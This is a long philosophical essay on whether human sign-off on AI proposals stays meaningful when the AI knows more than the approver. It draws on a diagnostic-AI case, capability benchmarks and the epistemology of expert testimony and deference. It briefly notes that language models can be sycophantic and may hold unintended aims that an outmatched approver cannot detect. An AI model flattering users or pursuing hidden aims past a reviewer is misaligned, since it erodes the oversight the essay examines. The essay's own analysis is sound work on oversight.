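# Can human approval stay meaningful when the AI knows more than the approver?

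## Approval, decision rights and the argument from superior context

Human approval is a common safeguard around AI systems. The system proposes an action or an output, which takes effect only if a person approves it. Programmers approve code changes this way, and physicians approve treatments. Approval is one form of human oversight, which *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 expert seminar, defines as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to keep risks sufficiently low. Other forms include watching a running system with the means to stop it, and re-examining an output after someone has contested it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People often justify giving the human the last word on the grounds that the human knows the facts of the case, the stakes, and what the people affected want. This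 justification weakens wherever the AI knows more about these things than the approver does.

In an invented but ordinary case, a man comes into an emergency department with fever, a cough and shadows on his chest scan. The physician suspects bacterial pneumonia. Her diagnostic system asks questions, requests tests and then suggests histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, and recommends a drug that can damage the kidneys. The system has been right about twice as often as she has on cases like this one. The pharmacy will not release the drug until she signs.

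The physician's signature is an approval (or sign-off), which is a human's yes or no to a proposed action or output that does not go ahead without a yes. She is the approver. She also holds a decision right, which is the recognised power to settle what is done, whether or not her choice is the best one. If she refuses the drug and prescribes an antibiotic, the man gets the antibiotic. Superior context means knowing more than the other party about the facts, the situation and what the people affected want. A person can have the decision right without superior context, and the physician probably does on the question of what is wrong with this man. The AI's advantage over her on that question is the knowledge gap.

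### Four things an approver may know better

"Knowing more" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an approver can be behind on one and ahead on another.

A medical decision draws on four kinds of knowledge. The first is general facts that hold for any patient, such as which fungi grow in which regions or how often a given pattern on a scan turns out to be a tumour. The second is this patient's situation today. He may have spent the weekend clearing out a chicken shed, or the laboratory may have been mixing up samples since Tuesday. The third is knowing how to do the task, including what to ask next, which test would best separate two candidate diseases, and when to stop testing. Someone can know many facts and still be poor at this. The fourth is knowing what the people affected want. The patient may prefer a somewhat worse chance of a cure to the risk of losing his kidneys.

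These kinds of knowledge differ in how easily they can be shared. Anyone can look up a general fact. People can learn about the chicken shed if somebody thinks to ask. Skill at the task can hardly be passed on by explanation. What the patient wants is an unusual case, because the patient knows this best and the physician learns it second-hand. It therefore supports his say over the treatment more directly than hers.

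*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects the hopes that researchers and lawmakers attach to human involvement. They hope, among other things, that humans will be better than AI systems at bringing in ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging single or unusual cases. These two hopes rest mostly on knowledge of the situation and of what people want, so they would still hold even if humans no longer knew more medical facts than AI systems.

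### The argument and where it comes from

The usual case for human approval, which can be called the argument from superior context, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision should rest with whoever has the better relevant knowledge.
2. Humans have the better relevant knowledge.
3. So humans should decide.

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is a classic source in economics for the idea that decisions belong where the knowledge is. Arguing against central planning, Hayek granted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. That knowledge is scattered across many people, changes from day to day, and is lost when officials reduce it to statistics for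 a central board. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the person on the spot, who he thought could learn enough about the rest of the economy from prices.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling turned the point into a theory of organisations in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). They call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to pass on and "general" when it is easy. An organisation can send general knowledge to whoever holds the decision right, but when the knowledge is specific, there is a case for giving the right to whoever holds the knowledge. That person has their own aims, however, so the organisation must either pay to measure and reward what they do or accept decisions that serve them at its expense. Jensen and Meckling would place each right where the combined cost of poor information and conflicting aims is lowest.

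The argument from superior context is based on who knows more and leaves out what the better-informed party is trying to achieve. On Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, both matter, so an AI with excellent information and the wrong aims would be a bad holder of a decision right. This is a reason to keep a human in charge even when the AI knows more. However, the approver still has to understand a particular proposal well enough to spot a wrong aim in it.

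Hayek's reasoning can favour letting an AI decide, a case he had no occasion to consider. Suppose an AI agent has spent a day inside a company's software, reading the files and running the tests, and the manager who must approve its change has read a one-page summary. The agent is the party on the spot. Anyone who accepts that whoever has the better knowledge should decide, and who finds that the AI has it, must conclude that the AI should decide. People who defend human approval only on the ground that the human knows more therefore have an argument against it when the AI knows more.

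### How much of the human advantage is left

The most direct evidence on the physician's case comes from Microsoft researchers' evaluation of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

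In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned 304 published cases into diagnostic exercises. The diagnostician, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four or a five counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of candidate diseases, one picks tests, one challenges the leading hypothesis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's consistency.

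EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that physicians without textbooks or the internet scored only 22% on the hard cases. Reference works added about 14 points, which still left physicians 47 points behind the system. Since books mainly supply general facts, much of the remaining gap probably comes from knowing how to do the task, though some may still be factual, because a physician can look up only what she already half suspects. The costs in the 2025 version also suggest that skill matters. OpenAI's model o3 reached 78.6% accuracy alone, at an estimated $7,850 a case, and 79.9% at $2,397 when the simulated panel organised its work. Physicians in that version spent $2,963 a case and reached 20%. The panel format added little to o3's accuracy but made it much more selective about tests, a skill people expect from an experienced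 clinician.

This is strong evidence against any general claim that the physician knows better. But it covers only two of the four kinds of knowledge, because the simulation removes the others. The physician and the system put the same kinds of questions to the same case file, so the physician cannot know anything about the situation that the system could not also find out. There are no mixed-up samples, and no patient whose manner worries her. If someone orders a test that the original case report does not mention, the gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the file. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI criticised older multiple-choice tests on the ground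 that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," but the new exercises also open with a short summary.

The patient's wishes play no part, since the grader looks at the diagnosis and nobody has to choose a treatment. The physicians also worked alone, though a hospital would often bring in specialists for such cases, and the simulations could not show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently. This would include some of the patient's particular situation that the simulations left out.

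Outside medicine, the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own is the time horizon, developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An approver who has half an hour to review a task that long cannot retrace the work. She knows less than the AI about how it did the task and about the particular situation, which the AI has been exploring as it worked. Because a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, an approver has many failures to catch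 if she can tell them from the successes.

The exact horizons are open to dispute. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, AI systems are much less reliable on long, messy projects than the headline figure suggests, and somebody needs to check their work. But the approver may not be well placed to do so, because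 the AI knows more about a proposal than she does as soon as it has put more skilled work into it than she has time to follow.

A more serious limit is that METR's measurements favour tasks that are easy to score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations, and that its researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI agents perform substantially worse when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. The AI's lead is therefore best documented in work where an automatic check could do much of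 the approver's job. Where no such check exists, the human may still know better, though there is less evidence either way.

By late 2026, then, the claim that humans have the better relevant knowledge is false as a general statement about facts, and false for a growing range of skilled tasks. It may still hold for work whose quality only judgement can assess. Who knows more about a particular situation depends on who has access to the information. A physician knows more about whatever was never recorded in the patient's file, while a software agent knows more than its manager about nearly everything that was recorded. An AI can also ask people what they want, and neither MAI-DxO's results nor the time horizons show whether a human or an AI would understand the answer better.

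Mixed results like these also raise a problem for the other premise. If the system knows more medicine and the physician knows more about the man's wishes, "whoever has the better relevant knowledge" doesn't identify anyone. One could let the system diagnose the disease and leave the treatment to the man and his physician. Or, following Jensen and Meckling, one could convey the man's wishes to the system, if that is easy enough, which would again weaken the case for requiring the physician's signature.

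### What the knowledge gap does to oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this. She needs causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects, which she can't do with a broken stop button. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She also needs enough self-control to choose any of the courses open to her and carry it through, which is hard if the job is so dull that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to reduce the risk.

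The knowledge gap threatens epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues describe as understanding what the system is doing, its risks and benefits, how one could intervene, what would follow from intervening and which of those results would be most desirable. They require enough knowledge for the purpose, not perfect knowledge, so an approver can meet the condition without knowing as much as the system. A physician who knows far less than the system can still meet it when the error is gross, such as a dose ten times too high or a drug to which the patient is allergic. She falls short when judging a proposal takes knowledge that the system has and she lacks, as it may when the patient could have either histoplasmosis or pneumonia. She is free to refuse and she means well, but she cannot tell whether refusing would lower the risk to the patient or raise it.

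Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If that is right, a well-meaning physician who cannot judge the proposal is not morally responsible for what comes of it, even though she signed the form. They also note the irony that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, for example in diagnosis, and that organisations then appoint those same experts to oversee them.

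Two questions bear on whether a doctor's approval of an AI system's diagnoses is still meaningful. One is whether the hospital can learn anything from her decision about whether a diagnosis is right. The other is whether it is still rational for her to withhold approval when she disagrees with the system. These can have different answers. Suppose the system errs in 17 of every 100 cases overall, and in 30 of every 100 that she would refuse. Her refusals are then informative, because they pick out cases where errors are more common than usual. But the system is still more likely to be right than wrong in each of those cases, so replacing its diagnosis with her own will usually be a mistake.

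The remaining question is whether the decision still rightfully belongs to a human. The man in the emergency department may refuse the drug even after hearing the system's full case for it. His refusal is not evidence about fungi, and it may be unwise, but most people would say the decision is his. It is much less clear whether something similar is true of the physician, who is deciding about someone else's body.

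## Trusting a source one cannot check

A physician who cannot judge a diagnosis of histoplasmosis may still have good reason to believe it. Nearly everyone is in the same position about most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Epistemic dependence means believing something on another's word without having the evidence for it or being able to assess that evidence.

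### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig argues that a layman who lacks an expert's good reasons for a claim can still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. The layman may know, for example, that the expert has done the necessary research. Hardwig holds that this makes the layman's belief rational even if he could never learn to do the research and could not assess or understand its results. Hardwig himself believes in relativity, although his losing struggle with first-year calculus makes him doubt that he could ever follow the evidence for it.

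His main argument is that the alternative has absurd results. If people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society's knowledge grew. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs.

Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. A manager who signs off a day's work by a software agent depends on the agent much as these physicists depended on one another.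 On the physics team, however, a person had done each piece of work and could answer questions about it.

Hardwig also claims that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert tells him. They show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and the case for relativity gets no stronger when one more layman learns that physicists have evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* replies that good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. The reply seems right for an approver, since a usually correct system's diagnosis of histoplasmosis should make her think histoplasmosis more likely. But Hardwig's point is a useful warning against double counting, because a system's verdict and the test results behind it are not two separate pieces of support.

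A layman's objection to an expert's claim may be devastating, but Hardwig thinks that only someone with the expertise can tell whether it is. The layman may have to accept that his objection is bad even though it still seems good to him. He may rationally refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can test the argument. When experts disagree and he cannot rank them, Hardwig advises him to suspend belief if he can. The physician can suspend belief about histoplasmosis, but she still has to decide whether to sign, because the man goes without the drug until she does.

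### How much to trust by default

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker before believing them. Reductionists require independent grounds for believing a speaker. David Hume thought people are right to believe reports because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and Elizabeth Fricker asks the hearer to assess whether the particular speaker is sincere and competent. Anti-reductionists such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady allow a hearer to believe a speaker by default unless there is a reason for doubt. Reid held that nature gave people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe others. Coady argued that nobody has observed enough to establish for themselves that testimony is reliable.

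Reid's reason for default trust is about human nature, so it doesn't obviously extend to a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the dispute over default trust concerns reliance on a speaker's word alone, which philosophers isolate by setting aside corroboration and known expertise. An approver usually has some of both, so the dispute matters less to them than it may seem.

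Both camps also accept that facts about the speaker can destroy a hearer's justification. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. A listener who then looked and saw that the speaker was blindfolded should stop believing him. Default trust also doesn't help when sources conflict. If one system diagnoses histoplasmosis and another tuberculosis, a default right to believe each of them gives the physician no way to choose.

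### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two options for the novice, who can try to settle the issue or try to assess the experts. Goldman chose the second because experts have such an advantage on the issue itself. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

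**Arguments.** Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The rest is exoteric, and anyone can judge it. A novice can seldom check the steps to a conclusion, but he may learn something from how the experts answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness gives them too.

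They are even weaker with an AI, because a language model answers quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this, because, as *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) points out, explanations from an opaque system help only people who already trust the explanations. The approver can still check the exoteric part, which takes no expertise to verify. If the case for histoplasmosis depends on the man having cleared out a chicken shed, the physician can ask him whether he did.

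**Agreement.** A second opinion seems to be the obvious remedy, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Take a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers. Let H be the hypothesis in question, X the event that one source endorses it and Y the event that another does. The two endorsements together multiply the odds of H by

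$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction is the first source's contribution. The second is what agreement adds, and it equals 1 whenever the second source is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong. Even a second source that agrees only 40% of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same in both cases.

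Suppose the physician initially gives histoplasmosis a probability of 20%, and the system is four times as likely to name it in patients who have it as in patients who don't. If the system names it, her probability rises to 50%. Agreement from an equally good second system would raise it to 80% if the two systems' errors were fully independent, but would leave it at 50% if the second were a copy of the first. If the second system agreed 90% of the time when the first was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, its agreement would raise her probability only to 60%.

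Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The source may have reached its view by a separate route, such as its own experiment, or it may have examined the first expert's reasons for flaws the expert had missed and found none that held up. Running the same model again provides neither kind of evidence. It can expose a random slip, but an error from the model's training will tend to recur on every run. Models from different companies may also learn from much the same text, so an approver needs to know how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

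**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree or a licence as another form of agreement, since established experts grant it to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. The nearest equivalents for an AI are test scores, a regulator's clearance and reports by outside evaluators. These have one advantage over a medical licence, because every copy of a model is the same and what evaluators learn about one copy holds for the others until the developer changes the model. But a person who passes a medical exam has usually learned much that the exam left out, and it is much less safe to assume this of a model. Certifiers who know less than the system also have the approver's difficulty in judging its answers, unless they have an answer key.

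**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows nothing about oncology can still take a study's sponsor into account. The same caution applies to an AI's developer. For example, Microsoft's own researchers ran the evaluation of MAI-DxO.

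The system's biases are harder to discover than a human expert's, because nobody can look up who pays it. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026), a master's thesis on AI and testimony, gives inappropriate exclusions from the training data as the counterpart of a human expert's bias. It also lists sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, among the traits that affect when people may rely on them. If the physician tells the system she suspects pneumonia and it agrees, its agreement is weaker evidence than if she had not mentioned her suspicion. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because the novice then gets the same slanted answer from everyone he asks. AI developers who use similar training methods could produce systems that share a bias in this way.

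### Track records and answers nobody can confirm

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. To use one, the novice has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and he can sometimes find out because a statement that only experts can check at one time may be checkable by anyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A person who keeps getting such things right must have some special way of knowing them, and the novice can conclude this without learning what it is. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor picks a medicine.

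This applies almost unchanged to AI wherever the right answer is later discovered. A laboratory may grow the fungus from the man's sample weeks later, and a hospital that records such results will learn how often the system is right about fungal infections. These records are less informative about treatments. If the man takes the drug and recovers, he might also have recovered on an antibiotic, and if the physician refuses to sign, nobody learns what the drug would have done.

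Some questions never get an answer that a layperson can check, such as whether a company would have done better under the strategy it rejected, or whether a philosophical argument is sound. An AI has no track record on such questions, so an approver can only extrapolate from its record on others. Goldman allows a similar inference between people: if experts with proven records train others, the trainees probably have similar abilities. Extrapolating from one kind of question to another requires reason to believe that both draw on the same ability. There is some reason to doubt this of current systems, which do best on work that a program can score. A good record on checkable work is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and probably overstates how well the system does there.

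Even complete and accurate records can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates a scientific community whose members estimate a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Each member tosses the coin once a round and updates their beliefs, some more carelessly than others. Everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version, members rank their colleagues by these records but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also shift their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records, by amounts that vary between members. Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the community that followed the best records was less accurate and much worse at recognising which members had the most accurate beliefs.

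Huang attributes this to early luck. After a handful of tosses, some members have good records by chance, and others copy them. Opinions then bunch together, and later records differ too little to distinguish good estimates from slightly worse ones. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, for example, someone who believes 0.7 will average a prediction score of 0.7900 in the long run, compared with 0.7896 for someone who believes 0.72. Accuracy improved greatly when members waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. It improved much less when half of them chose their informants at random. Huang contrasts this with a similar model by Bruner and Holman that gave a more hopeful result, partly because its members were much slower to learn whom to consult.

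The result applies better to a profession than to a single physician who merely consults a system, because the members of Huang's community gather their own evidence and also learn from one another. It doesn't show that such a physician should ignore the system's record. If doctors adopted the diagnoses of whichever system took an early lead, and developers trained the next systems on the files those doctors had signed, the leading system's mistakes would look like accepted medicine. The later systems' agreement with it would then be weak evidence that it was right.

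### Expert, authority or instrument

An AI's output may not be testimony at all. On most accounts, testifying means saying something with the intention of communicating it. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions, but grants that nobody can be certain. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) proposed a separate category. As Bell summarises it, AI-testimony conveys a proposition, comes from a process with no direct human involvement, and strikes the reader much as human testimony would. Bell objects that this leaves out an essay that a student has picked from several chatbot drafts and handed in, even if the professor learns something from it. Bell would rather treat an AI as if it were a human testifier wherever the differences between them don't affect the question. Bell thinks these differences don't affect the choice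 between two AI systems, so consensus, track record and bias matter there as they do with people.

If the output is not testimony, Reid's default trust does not apply to it, and an approver needs independent grounds even if the anti-reductionists are right about people. There may also be nobody to trust. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that trust in science holds between agents who can answer for what they do, and that scientists now depend on opaque systems that are not agents. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that humans can take responsibility for how an opaque system works, so trust can rest on them. These humans might be the developers or the hospital staff who tested the system, but they can hardly include the physician if all she did was sign.

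Some philosophers have asked whether an AI can be an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than oneself to get a given subject right. The traditional definition assumes that an authority has beliefs and passes them on by testimony. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that people already defer to sources that lack beliefs or do not testify. Hauswald therefore treats anything as an authority if it indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that one should adopt the view it suggests. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees. One could answer by borrowing from Goldman's definition of an expert, who must possess many truths about a field and also be able to handle new questions in it, which a diagnostic system can do but tree rings cannot. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also recognises artificial authorities, but warns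 that letting their view replace one's own is riskier because they are opaque and give no sign when they are failing.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that high accuracy does not make an AI an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. However, they think that when a person has successfully made such a system their own, the person and the system together can be both an expert and an authority. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a less demanding definition, on which an expert is someone with the capacity to help laypeople cognitively. MAI-DxO arguably meets this definition if "someone" can include a machine.

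In 2026 the dispute turned to opacity. A common argument is that laypeople may trust an AI as they trust a doctor, since they cannot follow an expert's reasoning either. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the idea that experts and AI systems are both black boxes that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that an AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise describes AI systems as instruments that learn, and says they blur the line between instruments and agents by making inferences that scientists used to make.

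Boisseau has a point about opacity, because a doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient but not to other doctors, who can catch her mistakes and warn him. Hardwig's chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence and can show it to colleagues. When an AI reaches a conclusion by steps that no human can follow, there is no such person at the end of the chain, and the approver must rely on tests of the system's results. Depending on such an AI is therefore riskier than depending on a doctor, though not irrational if the tests are good.

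These views imply different responsibilities for an approver. If the system is an authority in Hauswald's sense, the physician should normally believe it once she knows that it is reliable enough, and her approval is useful only if she has knowledge that the system lacks. If Ferrario and his colleagues are right, she and the system together make up the expert. The hospital must then test them as a pair, because Microsoft's evaluation scored MAI-DxO and the physicians separately. If the system is an instrument, she should ask how well its readings have matched the truth and whether it was tested on patients like this one. But unlike a thermometer, an AI may have picked up aims in training that its developers did not intend. Majszak and Sartori's mixed answer therefore seems the safest guide, because it gives an approver reason to ask about both accuracy and aims.

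On all of these views, an approver who cannot assess the content of a proposal needs evidence about its source. The physician needs to know how often the system has been right on chest infections that a laboratory later identified, who counted, and whether the "second opinion" on her screen comes from the same model. She cannot find this out at the bedside, so the hospital has to collect it before putting the system to use. Most of it will also apply to the next patient. That evening, she can check whether this man resembles the patients in the tests and whether the samples the system relied on are really his.

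## Should the better-informed view replace one's own?

Suppose the hospital collects this evidence and finds that the system is right far more often than the physician about infections like this man's. She still thinks he has pneumonia, partly because of how the scan looks and the many similar patients she has treated. On what philosophers call the total evidence view, she should treat the system's diagnosis as one weighty reason and combine it with her own. On the rival view, preemption, the diagnosis replaces her reasons.

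### From commands to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces considerations people would otherwise have weighed, rather than being added to them, because people will do better by following the order. For example, a driver in a country that drives on the left does not weigh the law against her own preference for driving on the right.

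Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in a 2012 book. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she restates her thesis that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces whatever reasons I already had for or against it. I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out myself. Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation device can be authoritative for her, so an AI system would not need a mind to qualify.

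Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, splits preemption into two demands. The layperson must adopt the authority's view, and she must hold it only because the authority does. If the system gives histoplasmosis a probability of 85%, so should the physician, whether she would have said 10% or 60% herself. The system's verdict screens off her reasons, making them irrelevant to the question. She may remember them, but she may no longer base her belief on them.

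### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is about accuracy. Raz made it about someone who must decide whether to sell some shares and gets advice from a financial expert. As Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, explains, all the investor knows about the expert is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. The argument has four steps:

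1. If he always follows her advice, he will make mistakes exactly as often as she does.
2. If he gives her advice extra weight but also counts his own judgement, he will sometimes go against her.
3. When he goes against her, he is more likely to be wrong than she is.
4. So he will make more mistakes overall than if he had always followed her.

Suppose that an AI system and an approver each diagnose patients who have one of two diseases. The system is right 95% of the time, the approver is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, both will be right in 665 and both wrong in 15. They will disagree in the other 320, where the system will be right 285 times and the approver 35 times. The approver is wrong in 30% of all cases but in 89% of the disagreements, so disagreeing with the much more accurate system is a sign that the approver is wrong.

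| What the approver does | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the system's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides in a random fifth of disagreements | 64 | 7 | 57 | 900 |
| Overrides on hunches | 71 | 14 | 57 | 907 |
| Overrides only on a reliable cue | 10 | 9 | 1 | 958 |
| Always follows her own view | 320 | 35 | 285 | 700 |

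The hunches in the table have some value. The approver has one in 40% of the disagreements in which she is right, and in only 20% of those in which the system is right. Acting on them still results in 43 fewer correct answers, because the system is right in about eight times as many disagreements as she is. The reliable cue might be a call from the laboratory saying it has mixed up some samples. Overriding the system on a cue improves the results only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

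Some experimental results fit the argument. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, as one would expect if they mixed its judgement with their own. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that seems to conflict with this, in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. The two findings are compatible because scrutiny helps when the reader can recognise mistakes in the advice, and the track-record argument assumes that she cannot.

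Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument fails to establish it for beliefs, because a believer can suspend judgement, whereas the investor can only sell or keep his shares. If the approver suspended judgement in all 320 disagreements, she would have 15 false beliefs, compared with 50 if she always believed the system, but she would also give up 285 true ones. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that a layperson should then do the same. She grants that someone who minds error more than they value truth could reasonably suspend judgement more often.

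This exception doesn't help an approver much, because she is in the investor's position. If she leaves the form unsigned while she thinks it over, the man goes without the drug, just as if she had refused. The track-record argument is therefore stronger for approval than for belief, provided the possible mistakes are about equally bad, an assumption Keren notes in Raz's version. If needlessly damaging a patient's kidneys were far worse than delaying the right drug, she might be right to refuse a proposal that is probably correct.

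Keren also denies that being more reliable than someone is enough to be an authority for them. In his example, Al is hopeless on some question and knows that Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. Al should not believe Sue, because he has no reason to think she has good grounds for her answer. Similarly, a hospital whose system was only slightly more reliable than a confused physician would need a better source before considering which of the two should prevail.

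### When the answers are probabilities

Sofia Bokros recast the argument in 2021 in terms of expected accuracy. Jäger reports that Bokros counts a source as an authority for anyone who judges its expected accuracy on a question to be higher than their own. One common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the distance between a probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. On this measure, any departure from the probability the evidence supports increases expected inaccuracy, but a small departure increases it very little. If the system puts histoplasmosis at 90% and the evidence supports 90%, an approver who moves to 80% adds 0.01 to their expected inaccuracy, and one who moves to 50% adds 0.16.

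This assumes that she is certain the system is the better judge. If she isn't, she can average the two probabilities according to how confident she is:

$$P_{\text{new}} = w \times P_{\text{AI}} + (1 - w) \times P_{\text{own}}$$

Here w is her confidence that the system is better placed to judge than she is. If w is 95%, the system's probability is 90% and her own is 20%, her new probability is 86.5%. Her own opinion now affects the result, and Lange cites Bokros's model as support for the total evidence view. But for a yes-or-no approval, the two views usually lead to the same answer when the system has a good record. If she approves the drug whenever histoplasmosis is more likely than not, she would refuse in this example only if w fell below 43%.

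### Objections to replacing one's reasons

One objection is that the layperson may know something the authority has missed. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight that would pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, though he may have had a good reason for his own plan that the instructor had not considered.

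The most careful defence of preemption deals with this by limiting preemption. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's view gives the layperson an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. If someone learns that a red light is shining on some objects, the fact that they look red no longer shows that they are red, however often the person looks again. In the same way, if the physician learns that the system, a much better judge, has already examined the scan, she should stop relying on her own reading of it, because adding her reading to the system's verdict would count the scan twice.

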